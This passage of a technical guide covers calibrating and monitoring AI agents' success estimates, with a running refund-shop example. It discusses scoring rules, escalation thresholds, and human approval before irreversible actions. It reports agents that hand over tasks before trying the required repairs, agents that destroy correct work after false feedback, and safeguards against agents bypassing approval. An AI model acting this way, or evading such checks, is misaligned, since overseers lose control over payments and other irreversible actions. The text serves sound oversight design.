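4. Group the pairs by step number, and calculate the calibration error, AUROC and Brier score for each group. Note how many runs each group contains, because few runs may reach the later steps.
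5. To get margins of error, resample whole runs rather than steps. Ten estimates from one run share a single outcome, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If the estimates come from a fitted model, refit it for each resample. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, refitting roughly doubled the margins of error. If the data contain several attempts at each task, draw tasks instead of runs.
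6. Do the same for the *step-count baseline*, a simple model that predicts success from only the number of steps taken so far and the step limit.

### Errors that cancel

The *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) of Lin and colleagues applies the ordinary ECE to all checkpoints together. The analyst pools the pairs from every step, sorts them into bins by the size of the estimate, and calculates

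TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | success rate in bin m − mean estimate in bin m |

where nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m and n is the total. Long runs have more checkpoints, so they count for more. A second version gives every run the same total weight.

A low TC-ECE can hide large errors. Suppose a monitor follows 100 of the shop's longer disputes and always estimates a 0.65 chance of success. The shop checks the monitor at steps 10 and 30, and only 20 disputes are still going by step 30. The *signed gap* at a step is the mean estimate minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step.

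| Checkpoint | Runs still going | Runs that succeeded | Success rate | Estimate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Step 30 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 |
| Both together | 120 | 78 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The TC-ECE is zero because the many small underestimates at step 10 cancel the few large overestimates at step 30. A team that relied on it would trust an estimate of 0.65 for runs of which four out of five fail.

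Reporting the largest ECE at any step partly helps, but ECE tends to be too high in small groups. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor on one of their data sets. The ECE at its worst step was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE, and a ratio of five was still within the normal range. The signed gap needs far fewer runs and also shows the direction of the error.

### Results on short question runs

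Lin and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps. At every step, the agent gave the probability that its final answer would be right. It succeeded in 66% of runs. The signed gap rose from −0.17 at step 1 to +0.32 at step 6, although the TC-ECE looks moderate at 0.125. Few runs reached step 6, since 201 of the 300 took exactly three steps. Still, in all 5,000 resamples, the gap was larger late in the run than early.

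Part of the rise probably comes from which runs are still going, as in the dispute example. The three-step runs succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for the 15 runs that reached the limit. An agent that kept giving the same estimate would therefore become overconfident as the easier questions dropped out.

The researchers then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. More of its runs succeeded (72%), but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by an average of 0.25 early in the run and 0.61 late, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. A team that upgrades to a more accurate model can't assume that the estimates have improved too.

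Grouping checkpoints by the share of the run completed can be misleading. The first checkpoint of a three-step run comes a third of the way through, so the first quarter contains only checkpoints from longer runs, which failed more often. Under this grouping, the Qwen agent looked overconfident at the start, although it was underconfident at step 1.

### The step count as a competitor

Lin and colleagues applied the same test to their ALFWorld runs. Each cell in the table gives the TC-ECE, Brier score and AUROC, with all checkpoints pooled.

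| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 / 0.251 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.595 / 0.293 |
| Stated chance, recalibrated | 0.028 / 0.229 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.196 / 0.549 | <0.001 / 0.098 / 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.226 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.109 / 0.662 |
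| Step count alone | 0.046 / 0.228 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.168 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.089 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the number of steps so far did better than the agent's stated chance of success on all three measures. Failed runs there tend to be longer, so the step count was a good predictor. Llama's stated chances were usually higher in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. In the last ten steps, Llama's stated chances were on average 0.83 above the actual success rate, and Qwen's were 0.42 above it.

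On HotpotQA, the stated chance ranked runs slightly better than the step count, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The product's larger advantage remained significant. With Gemini, runs were so short and similar in length that the step count ranked them no better than guessing (0.495). Both the stated chance and the product did better.

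The comparison also depends on when the monitor has to decide. If it judges every run at the same step, the step count is identical across runs, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured both signals for an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld. Over all steps, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the step count. In the first three steps, confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and the step count 0.50.

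Hathidara also separated the ability to identify hard tasks from the ability to identify which attempts at a given task are going badly. The usual AUROC combines the two. When every step received the average confidence for its task, the AUROC in the first three steps was 0.83. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, it was 0.61. Limiting the comparison to the same step of the same task can also remove the effect of position.

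Hathidara rewarded agents for stating confidences that matched the outcome of the run, and the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. However, only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agents had mostly learned to state low confidences. A constant estimate of 5% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.05, which is roughly the Brier score the trained agents achieved.

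Ranking in the first three steps improved from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because the agent recognized hard tasks sooner. The agent didn't get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although in a second environment, TextWorld, it showed some improvement at this in the first few steps. A monitor that recognizes only hard tasks could send difficult disputes to a person at the start, but it would miss an easy refund that goes wrong at step 4.

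### What recalibration can't repair

Lin and colleagues recalibrated the stated chances with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each score with a success rate from past runs and never gives a higher score a lower probability. Like Platt scaling, it therefore can't reverse a bad ranking. For Llama on ALFWorld, higher scores went with more failures, so the best fit was a flat line that gave every checkpoint a probability of about 0.11.

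This constant is almost perfectly calibrated, because 11% of the checkpoints came from successful runs. Although 32% of runs succeeded, failed runs lasted longer and supplied more checkpoints. The constant's Brier score is 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098. The AUROC rose from 0.293 to 0.498 only because nearly all the scores were now tied. A team that looked only at calibration error would have chosen this estimate over the other three, although it carries no information about which runs will fail.

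A single curve for all steps also can't correct an error that changes during the run, because an estimate of 0.8 gets the same correction at step 1 and step 6. On HotpotQA, recalibration reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. The shop could fit a separate curve for each checkpoint or, if it has too few runs, add the step number as an input. Either change can correct the shifting error and may improve the ranking across steps, but it won't improve the ranking among runs at the same step.

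A live monitor doesn't know how long a run will last, so including the final length as an input makes any of these models look better than it is. On HotpotQA, adding the final length to the step-count baseline raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, it lowered the baseline's Brier score from 0.168 to about 0.003. The baseline could then predict almost every outcome, because runs that reached the step limit usually failed.

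### Scoring every estimate in the run

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) argues that the usual measures can all give a good score to a monitor that reports the wrong probabilities. The paper defines the right estimate at each step as the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued many times from the same prefix. A suitable measure should give its best average score only to a monitor that reports this probability at every step.

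AUROC doesn't meet this requirement because it uses only the order of the scores. Calibration error doesn't meet it either, because a monitor that always reports the average success rate has zero calibration error.

The Brier score has the required property for a single estimate, but many studies first reduce a run to one number, such as the mean or the lowest estimate. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 at the first step and then becomes either 0.7 or 0.3. An honest monitor's mean estimate is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the true chance at the second step. If the monitor exaggerates its second estimate to 0.9 or 0.1, its mean becomes 0.7 or 0.3, and it gets a better Brier score than the honest one. If the study uses the lowest estimate, the monitor can gain by reporting 1 at the first step. If the study uses only the last estimate, the earlier ones don't affect the score.

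Raghu and colleagues therefore score each step separately and add up the results. Their *Trajectory Proper Score* is

score = Σₜ wₜ × S(estimate at step t, final outcome)

S can be the negative Brier score or the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher is better for both. The weights wₜ are positive and by default decline evenly over the run. In a ten-step run, the first step has a weight of 0.18 and the last 0.02. Raghu and colleagues prove that with fixed weights, the average score is highest only if every estimate is right.

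Their experiments don't quite meet the condition of fixed weights, because the weights depend on each run's final length. Suppose half of all runs succeed, successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 40. The first step then has a weight of 0.18 in successful runs but 0.05 in failed ones. An estimate of 0.79 gets the best average score at that step, although the true chance of success is 0.5. A team can avoid this by setting each step's weight in advance, using the step limit instead of the run's actual length.

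In the main experiment, an agent built on Gemma 4 31B completed 201 τ²-bench conversations and succeeded in 44% of them. Its stated confidence was nearly always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling changed these values to about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

| Estimate | AUROC | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62 | −6.35 | 0.543 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.61 | −0.68 | 0.243 |
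| Always 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.247 |

The AUROC barely changed, and it changed at all only because the researchers fitted separate curves to two halves of the data. The log score improved greatly, but much of that improvement reflects its heavy penalty for confident mistakes. A confidence of 1.00 in a run that fails would incur an infinite penalty, so Raghu and colleagues cap estimates at 0.999999, which gives each such mistake a penalty of 13.8 points. The Brier score shows the same improvement on a less extreme scale. By either score, the recalibrated estimates were only slightly better than a constant estimate.

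A second experiment tested the effect of cutting runs off at a step limit. Of 500 runs on WebShop, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 that ended because the agent's output was malformed. Of the other 308, 163 finished and 145 reached the 30-step limit without a result. Finished runs averaged only ten steps, but the agent's confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Counting the cut-off runs as failures improved the average log score from −0.82 to −0.66. This happened because the recalibrated confidence was fairly low, as it should be for runs that fail, even though the monitor was no better than before.

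A shop that treats an unfinished refund as a failure can label the run that way. Labeling is harder if the run might have succeeded with more time, because its outcome is then unknown. Raghu and colleagues offer a correction that estimates the chance of success from the cut-off point, but it assumes that the stop had nothing to do with how the run was going. This assumption can hold for a fixed step limit, but not when a monitor stops runs because they look bad.

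*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler presentation for robots. It plots the Brier score at successive points in the run, with a horizontal line for a constant estimate equal to the average success rate. Wherever the monitor's curve is above the line, the team would do better to ignore the monitor. The paper also reports that training each estimate towards the next one in the run, rather than directly towards the final outcome, can lower the Brier score.

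### Which measure suits which decision

| What the shop wants to do | What the estimate must get right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Review a fixed number of runs | The order of the runs | Share of failures among the lowest-scoring runs, and AUROC |
| Weigh the cost of a review against the expected loss | The probability | Signed gap near the threshold, and Brier or log score against a constant |
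| Prevent wrong payments | The timing of the alarm | Share of all failures flagged before step 8, and false alarms |

If reviewers can check 20 refunds a day, the shop only needs the riskiest 20 to be at the top of the list. It does no harm if every estimate is 0.2 too high, because the order stays the same. The shop should measure how well the estimates rank runs at the point where it chooses which ones to review, since pooling all steps gives the step count an advantage it may not have at that point. A later section covers risk-coverage curves, which show the effect of changing the number of reviews.

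A rule that compares the expected loss from an error with the cost of a review needs an accurate probability of success. Suppose a wrong refund costs 50 dollars and a review costs 5. If the monitor reports a 95% chance of success, the expected loss is 2.50 dollars and a review isn't worth its cost. If the true chance is 80%, the expected loss is 10 dollars and the shop should have paid for the review. The average calibration error matters less than the error among estimates near 90%, where the expected loss equals the cost of a review and the decision changes.

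An alarm can prevent a failure only if it comes in time. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 bad refunds, but 35 of those alarms come after the payment. It detects 80% of failures but can prevent at most 45%. The shop should calculate this share from all 100 failures, including the 20 the monitor missed, and measure false alarms on successful runs over the same steps before payment.

If the team wants to save computing time by stopping runs early, it can instead plot the accuracy of early predictions against the share of steps saved. Gill and colleagues did this for a version of Precog-RM trained on unfinished runs, which ended a run once the predicted chance of either success or failure rose above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, its predictions were right 74–77% of the time. Calibrated estimates would have been right at least 80% of the time, so the model was somewhat overconfident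 when it stopped runs.

### When the monitor already intervenes

Once reviewers act on the alarms, outcomes no longer show how good the monitor is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refunds would go wrong without a monitor. The monitor flags 100 refunds, 60 of which would have gone wrong, and reviewers correct 50 of those 60.

| | Without reviews | As recorded with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 100 flagged refunds | 60 | 10 |
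| Failures among the 900 others | 40 | 40 |
| Share of alarms followed by a failure | 60% | 10% |
| Share of failures that the monitor flagged | 60% | 20% |
| AUROC of the alarm | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The monitor looks almost useless in the records because the reviews worked. If the shop retrains the monitor on these records, it may learn that orders with two matching items are safe, since reviewers fixed most of the refunds on those orders. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) constructs a case in which this kind of updating makes a better model appear worse.

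Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients are at risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors who treated more patients in response to alerts. The measured AUROC fell as the treatments became more frequent and more effective, although the software's predictions had not changed. The failure rate among cases without an alert remains accurate if the software affects treatment only through its alerts. In the refund example, the shop can still see that 40 of the 900 unflagged refunds failed.

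Ansari and colleagues correct the other figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the treatments prevented, which requires a good estimate of the treatments' effects. Their method covers only one prediction per patient, so it would need further work before it could be used for a monitor that updates its estimate at every step.

The more direct solution is a *holdout set*, a random share of cases in which nobody acts on the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) analyses how large it should be. A larger set makes the updated model more accurate but leaves more cases unprotected. Other cases that were scored but not acted on are not a substitute, because they are not a random sample. The flagged refunds that reviewers leave alone, for example, are mostly ones that looked fine to them.

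The shop could let a random 10% of flagged refunds continue without review and count each of them ten times when it calculates the monitor's accuracy. That is reasonable for 50-dollar refunds but not for actions that could cause serious harm. When the alarm comes just before the payment, reviewers can supply the missing label by recording whether the agent's planned refund was correct, before they make any changes to it. This doesn't work as well for an early alarm, because the agent might still have corrected itself.

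Even an accurate monitor can make results worse if the interventions are bad. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted failure during a run, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. On HotpotQA, even the least harmful version of the intervention cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%. With two other models, the least harmful version lowered the success rate by 2 points for one and left it unchanged for the other.

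To predict the effect, Vasudev and colleagues run about 50 tasks with and without interventions. They measure the failure rate without interventions (p), the share of failures that interventions turn into successes (r) and the share of successes that they turn into failures (d):

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot on ALFWorld, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56, which gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain from any version was 2.8 points.

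Both r and d can be above zero by chance, because an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent had a 10% chance of success on every task, comparing two sets of runs without any intervention would give an r of 10% and a d of 90%, even though the overall change would average zero. To measure how often its interventions rescue or ruin runs, a team should therefore run the tasks a second time without interventions and use the differences between those two sets as a baseline. It should also test the intervention it plans to use, because a reviewer who asks the customer which headphones they meant may rescue far more runs than a generic warning to the agent.

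## Set the rule for escalating

An escalation threshold should follow from what a wrong outcome costs, what help costs and how likely the help is to work. The refund examples so far have used round thresholds such as 0.7, which may be far too high or too low for a particular shop.

### A threshold from costs

Shaikh compares two ways to go on after step t of T: the agent escalates now, or it finishes alone. Let b be the success estimate and q the probability that whoever takes over gets the right outcome. A wrong outcome costs L, an escalation costs γ, and each further step by the agent costs κ. The expected costs from this point on are

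escalate: γ + (1 − q)L

finish alone: (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L

Steps already taken don't appear, because the shop has paid for them either way. Escalating is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The threshold starts from q, because a more reliable helper is worth calling more often. The term γ/L lowers it when the penalty for calling the helper is large compared with the loss from a mistake. The last term raises it slightly early in the run, when escalating avoids more of the remaining steps.

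Suppose handing a refund to a specialist costs 40 dollars, and the specialist gets it right 95% of the time. A wrong refund costs 100 dollars, including the correction and lost business, and each agent step costs 50 cents. The success estimates in the table come from the running odds update.

| After step | Success estimate | Threshold | Cost of escalating | Cost of finishing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
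| 4 | 0.52 | 0.58 | $45 | $51 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.565 | $45 | $41 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.55 | $45 | $32 |

The shop should escalate at step 4. If it waits until step 10, the rule will no longer trigger an escalation, even though nobody has found out which headphones the customer meant.

An error of only 0.06 in either the success estimate or q would reverse the decision at step 4. If a wrong refund cost only 40 dollars, the threshold at step 10 would be below zero, so no estimate could justify paying the specialist.

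### When a person takes over

Shaikh's formula describes a small language model that hands over to a larger one. The larger model receives text, including the partial reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and any evidence found. γ has to include the cost of reading this text. When a person takes over instead, reading is often the largest part of γ. γ should also include the customer's wait, which grows when reviewers are busy.

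A person's accuracy, q, depends on the case and on what the person can see, but Shaikh treats it as a constant. Suppose the specialist has only the agent's log, can't contact the customer, and is right 80% of the time. The threshold at step 4 then falls from 0.58 to 0.43, so an estimate of 0.52 no longer justifies escalation. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats the choice of expert and the choice of what information to give them as one decision, because the same information may correct one expert's mistake and add little to another's judgement.

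The formula also assumes that the agent's work ends when it escalates. A specialist might instead answer one question and hand the refund back. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) covers this case. At each step, it compares the long-term results of letting the expert act now and letting the software act now, with the software still able to defer later in both cases. For the refund agent, the cost of escalating would then include the agent's remaining steps and any mistakes in them.

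### The value of waiting

The agent has a third option, which is to take one more step and then decide again. Finding the best moment to stop and ask for help is an *optimal stopping* problem. Shaikh solves it backwards from the last step. If V(b) is the lowest expected cost from a given point on, then

at the last step: V(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L }

at earlier steps: V(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + expected V after the next step }

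A correct estimate doesn't rise or fall on average, but waiting can still be worthwhile because new evidence may change the decision. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if nobody expects the share price to rise.

The refund agent has to decide by step 7, since it sends the money at step 8. At step 4 the estimate is 0.52, and there is a 74% chance that the next three steps all look ordinary. If they do, the estimate rises to 0.60, and finishing alone costs 41 dollars. If not, a weak step lowers the estimate to about 0.3, and the shop escalates for 45 dollars. Waiting costs 43.60 dollars on average, including the extra steps, which is 1.40 dollars less than escalating at once. On these numbers the shop should wait at step 4, although under the simple threshold it would escalate.

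This calculation is valid only if steps 5 to 7 provide evidence about the doubt, and in the refund run they don't. If the estimate stays at 0.52, as it should, the shop will escalate at step 7 anyway and will have wasted 1.50 dollars. Waiting makes sense only if a coming step could settle the question, for example by opening earlier messages in which the customer may have named the product.

By step 10, the threshold of 0.55 is wrong because q is no longer 0.95. If the specialist can recover the money from only 30% of wrong refunds, a review saves at most 30 dollars and costs 40, so it isn't worth paying for even when the refund is certainly wrong. The shop should so solve the stopping problem by working backwards from step 7.

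### Shaikh's simulation and coding test

Shaikh proved that the best policy is still to apply a threshold to the success estimate at each step, provided the signals are independent once the outcome is known. The threshold may both rise and fall during the run. Expensive steps are a reason to escalate early, and informative steps are a reason to wait.

He then simulated 40,000 questions that a small model answers in 40 steps. The small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. He set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each step.

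| Rule | Right answers | Cost of steps and escalations | Questions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Large model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple cost threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | – |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple threshold starts at 0.83, well above the small model's 60% success rate, so it escalated 62% of the questions at the first step. The optimal thresholds stayed below 0.1 until the end because waiting carried little penalty and every step was informative. A constant threshold tuned on the same kind of data did almost as well, so a team may not need to calculate the optimal thresholds. Several rules beat the large model, but this means little because the simulated large model fails equally often on easy and hard questions.

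The quality of the estimate matters more than these differences between rules. With the simple threshold, the extra cost of using an imperfect estimate is at most L times its average error. For the refund shop, an average error of 0.10 could cost up to 10 dollars per run. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing questions look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% to 37% because the monitor did not escalate those questions.

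Shaikh also tested the approach on 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. He had registered three predictions in advance, and the test confirmed two of them:

- Escalating partway through an answer was more efficient than waiting for a complete one. To reach about 75% accuracy, it used 30% fewer generated tokens.
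- The estimate ranked answers better as more of the text appeared. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76.

The remaining prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, is still untested on real models. The test used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence about optimal stopping. It covered one pair of models writing short programs without tools, and it counted tokens from the large and small models equally, which understates the cost of escalating.

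The large model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the small model had failed. So a shop that measures its specialist's accuracy on ordinary refunds will overestimate q for doubtful refunds and escalate too often.

### Equal risk, unequal benefit

A threshold on risk alone treats two runs the same if they are equally likely to fail, even when help would improve one much more than the other. Suppose a second refund also has an estimate of 0.52 after step 4, but the uncertainty is about a delivery date that the courier has lost. The specialist can't recover the date either and would be right only 55% of the time. Escalating that run costs $85, while letting the agent finish costs $51.

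Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the decision should depend on the *intervention advantage*. For an action i after a prefix h, this is

Aᵢ(h) = E[ U | take action i after h ] − E[ U | continue after h ]

where U is the value of the outcome minus all costs. For the specialist, it is 6 dollars in the headphones run and −34 dollars in the delivery run. Shaikh's inequality gives the same answers if the shop estimates q separately for each run, which would lower the threshold for the delivery run to 0.18. The objection therefore applies to using one threshold for every run.

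*Chow's rule*, from 1970, describes when a single threshold is enough. As Lin and colleagues present it, a classifier should decline to answer when its highest class probability is below 1 − λ, where λ is the cost of declining as a share of the cost of an error. In the refund example, escalating always costs 45 dollars and an error costs 100, so λ is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.55, which matches Shaikh's final threshold. The rule works because declining has the same value in every case, but the value of help for an agent varies because some mistakes are easy to repair and others are permanent.

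In *learning to defer*, which doesn't assume a fixed value, the system passes a case on when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the fee. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a model to do this by adding "defer" to its possible answers. Training raises the score for "defer" on cases the expert tends to get right. Lin and colleagues point out that several plausible confidence-based training methods can miss the best rule even with unlimited data.

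### Measuring what help would gain

Intervention advantage is hard to estimate because a log records only what happened after the action the agent took. If the specialist took over, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded alone. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulators. They replayed a run to a given step, then tried every option from there: continue, hand over or quit.

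In ALFWorld, among prefixes with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best choice for 46% and quitting for 48%. The two groups were mixed across the whole range of scores. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the decisions.

They then trained the same kind of predictor on different labels and measured *regret*, the value lost compared with the best option in hindsight. Regret was 0.51 when the predictor was trained on failure, 0.12 when it was trained on whether the expert would succeed, and 0.09 when it was trained on the value of the expert's outcome. These tests used a near-perfect expert. When the expert could take only two or three steps, only a predictor that estimated both the expert's outcome and the agent's did better than one trained on failure.

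The advantage held up with a real helper. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, small agents could hand over to GPT-5.4.

| Policy | Runs handed over | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose by predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The experiment didn't separate the effect of quitting hopeless runs sooner from the effect of better handovers, so the improvement may come partly from quitting. The scoring also encouraged quitting, since a failure lowered the score as much as a success raised it. The gain was small on mathematics and factual questions, where the only help was having the same model check its own answer.

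Trying the alternative roughly doubled the cost of collecting training data, though running only a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit in one set of tests. A shop can try both options on the same refund with a copy of its database and simulated customers, but it can't process a real refund twice. For real refunds, it could send a random share of comparable cases to the specialist and compare the results with the agent's. If the agent succeeds about 90% of the time and the specialist 95%, the shop needs roughly 210 refunds in each group to measure the difference to within five percentage points. It would need that many for each type of doubt it wants to treat separately.

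If the shop has less data, it can sort past escalations by reason and record how often the specialist fixed each kind. Even a rough table that separates ambiguous products from lost delivery dates would let the shop distinguish the two example runs.

### Handing over a single step

An agent can also get help with one decision and then carry on. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a small model run the task and call a large one whenever the token probabilities of the proposed action indicate too much uncertainty. They chose the threshold that would have produced about five calls per run across 100 earlier runs, rather than deriving it from costs.

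In 400 ALFWorld runs, Qwen3-80B with help from Qwen3-480B succeeded 79.0% of the time, and inference cost $15. Using the large model alone raised the success rate to 79.3% and the cost to $52. However, calling the large model at random steps reached 76.0%, and the margins of error on these success rates are two to three points. Much of the benefit may come from calling the large model at all, with the uncertainty score adding a little.

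The calls in ALFWorld came mostly late in the run, because the small model became less certain as it got deeper into a bad plan. Late calls do little harm when a simulated agent can still turn back, but the refund agent would escalate after it had already sent the money.

### Choosing the response

Escalation to a specialist is one of several possible responses, and often not the cheapest.

| Response | What calls for it | Refund example |
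|---|---|---|
| Retry | A tool failed by chance, and repeating the action is safe | The price look-up times out |
| Check | A record or a written rule can settle the doubt | Compare the refund with the order before paying |
| Ask a question | The request is unclear, and the user knows the answer | "Which pair do you mean?" |
| Seek approval | The next action is costly or irreversible, and a person can judge it quickly | Confirm the item and amount at step 7 |
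| Hand over | The task needs knowledge or authority that the agent lacks | The customer disputes the return policy |
| Stop | Nobody available can complete the task, or continuing would add to the damage | The order came from a different shop |

Suppose asking the customer a question costs 2 dollars in delay and the answer raises the chance of success to 0.92. Adding 3 dollars for the remaining steps and 8 for the remaining risk brings the expected cost to 13 dollars, compared with 45 for the specialist and 51 for finishing alone. Lin and colleagues describe choosing the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention. "Which pair?" reduces that uncertainty here, while "Why are you returning them?" probably doesn't.

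Retrying can ruin a run that would otherwise have succeeded. When Vasudev and colleagues had Qwen3-8B undo and retry doubtful actions on HotpotQA, they tried six alarm thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9. The agent succeeded in 43% to 54% of runs, compared with 57% when left alone. Nearly all of the damage on that benchmark came from interrupting the first two steps. Even an alarm that fired only in failing runs would have added 4 to 8 points for the three models tested. Running the task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but this suits only tasks without side effects.

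Checks against records work better when they are specific. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a company's policy into code and yes-or-no questions before the agent starts work. When the agent proposes to change a record, the code compares the proposal with the data, and a separate model uses the conversation to answer the questions. If the check finds a violation, the agent is told why and revises its proposal. After two revisions, the next proposal goes through unchecked, so the method can't replace approval for payments.

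The same system also checks for handovers that come too early. On simulated telecom support, agents often handed over the task before trying the required repairs, and the system sent them back with a list of the remaining steps. With all the checks on, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 points across eight models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Results on airline tasks were mixed. The researchers had switched off the handover check for those tasks because it flagged 26% of handovers in conversations that ended well.

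### Approval before irreversible actions

Some actions should wait for a person's approval, however high the estimated chance of success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three groups. The agent takes safe, reversible actions, such as searches, without asking. It also takes recoverable actions, such as editing a file, but notifies the user. It needs explicit approval to delete data or send money. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires human approval by default for every irreversible call, and relaxes this only for sets of agent instructions that have passed a verification process.

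The main argument for a fixed rule is that the confidence estimate tends to fail on the same runs as the agent. An agent that always assumes the cheaper pair may report 0.97 confidence at step 4, and no threshold will catch the mistake.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) suggests that a fixed rule can prevent many unnecessary corrections without any score. It studied agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly tells them it is faulty. One safeguard blocked every destructive action until the agent cited evidence from the files or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced unnecessary corrections by about 72%. Another blocked such actions only when the conversation showed signs of trouble, and it reduced unnecessary corrections by about 74%.

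Requiring approval for every payment can still fit the cost rule, because an approval costs much less than a full takeover. Suppose an approval costs 2 dollars and catches 90% of wrong refunds. If each error costs 100 dollars, approval is worthwhile whenever more than 2.2% of refunds would be wrong. If the agent improves until only 1% are wrong, approval is worthwhile only where an error would cost more than about 220 dollars, and the shop could let smaller refunds through automatically. The shop should estimate these error rates from the outcomes of past refunds of the same kind, rather than from the agent's confidence in the current one.

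The 90% depends on the approver paying attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click "approve" by reflex. It recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, so that only the ones that matter reach a person. The request also has to show what the agent is unsure about. The message "Refund 40 dollars for headphones?" looks fine to anyone who can't see that the order contains two pairs.

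A fixed limit in program code can protect the shop even when an approver makes a mistake. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent in live use whose orders all pass through code that caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The agent can't override these limits. The value caps never block an order that closes an option position, because that could trap the owner in a risky position.

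The agent must also be unable to bypass the approval. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the credential for the irreversible action only to a component that verifies the approval, and records the evidence the reviewer saw. In the refund system, the agent would have no direct access to the payment service. Each approval would cover one item and one amount, and would lapse if the agent changed either before paying.

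## Decide whether the agent or a separate monitor raises the question

The agent can apply an escalation rule itself, choosing when to use a tool that asks a question or hands over the task. Alternatively, a separate monitor can compute the success estimate and interrupt the run when the estimate is too low.

| | The agent asks | A monitor interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Everything in the agent's context, including its reasoning | The log, token probabilities if the model provides them, and the outcomes of past runs |
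| Cost | A tool, an instruction and a few tokens per question | A score at every step, and labelled runs for setting the threshold |
| Typical failures | It misses a false assumption, or recognizes a problem and carries on | It interrupts sound runs, misses doubts that leave no trace in the log, or can't say what to ask |

At step 4 of the refund run, the agent has just looked at both pairs, so it is well placed to write "Which pair do you mean?" But if it assumes the cheaper pair, it has no reason to ask. A monitor could still flag the step, because refunds on orders with two matching items have often gone wrong, but someone would have to write the question.

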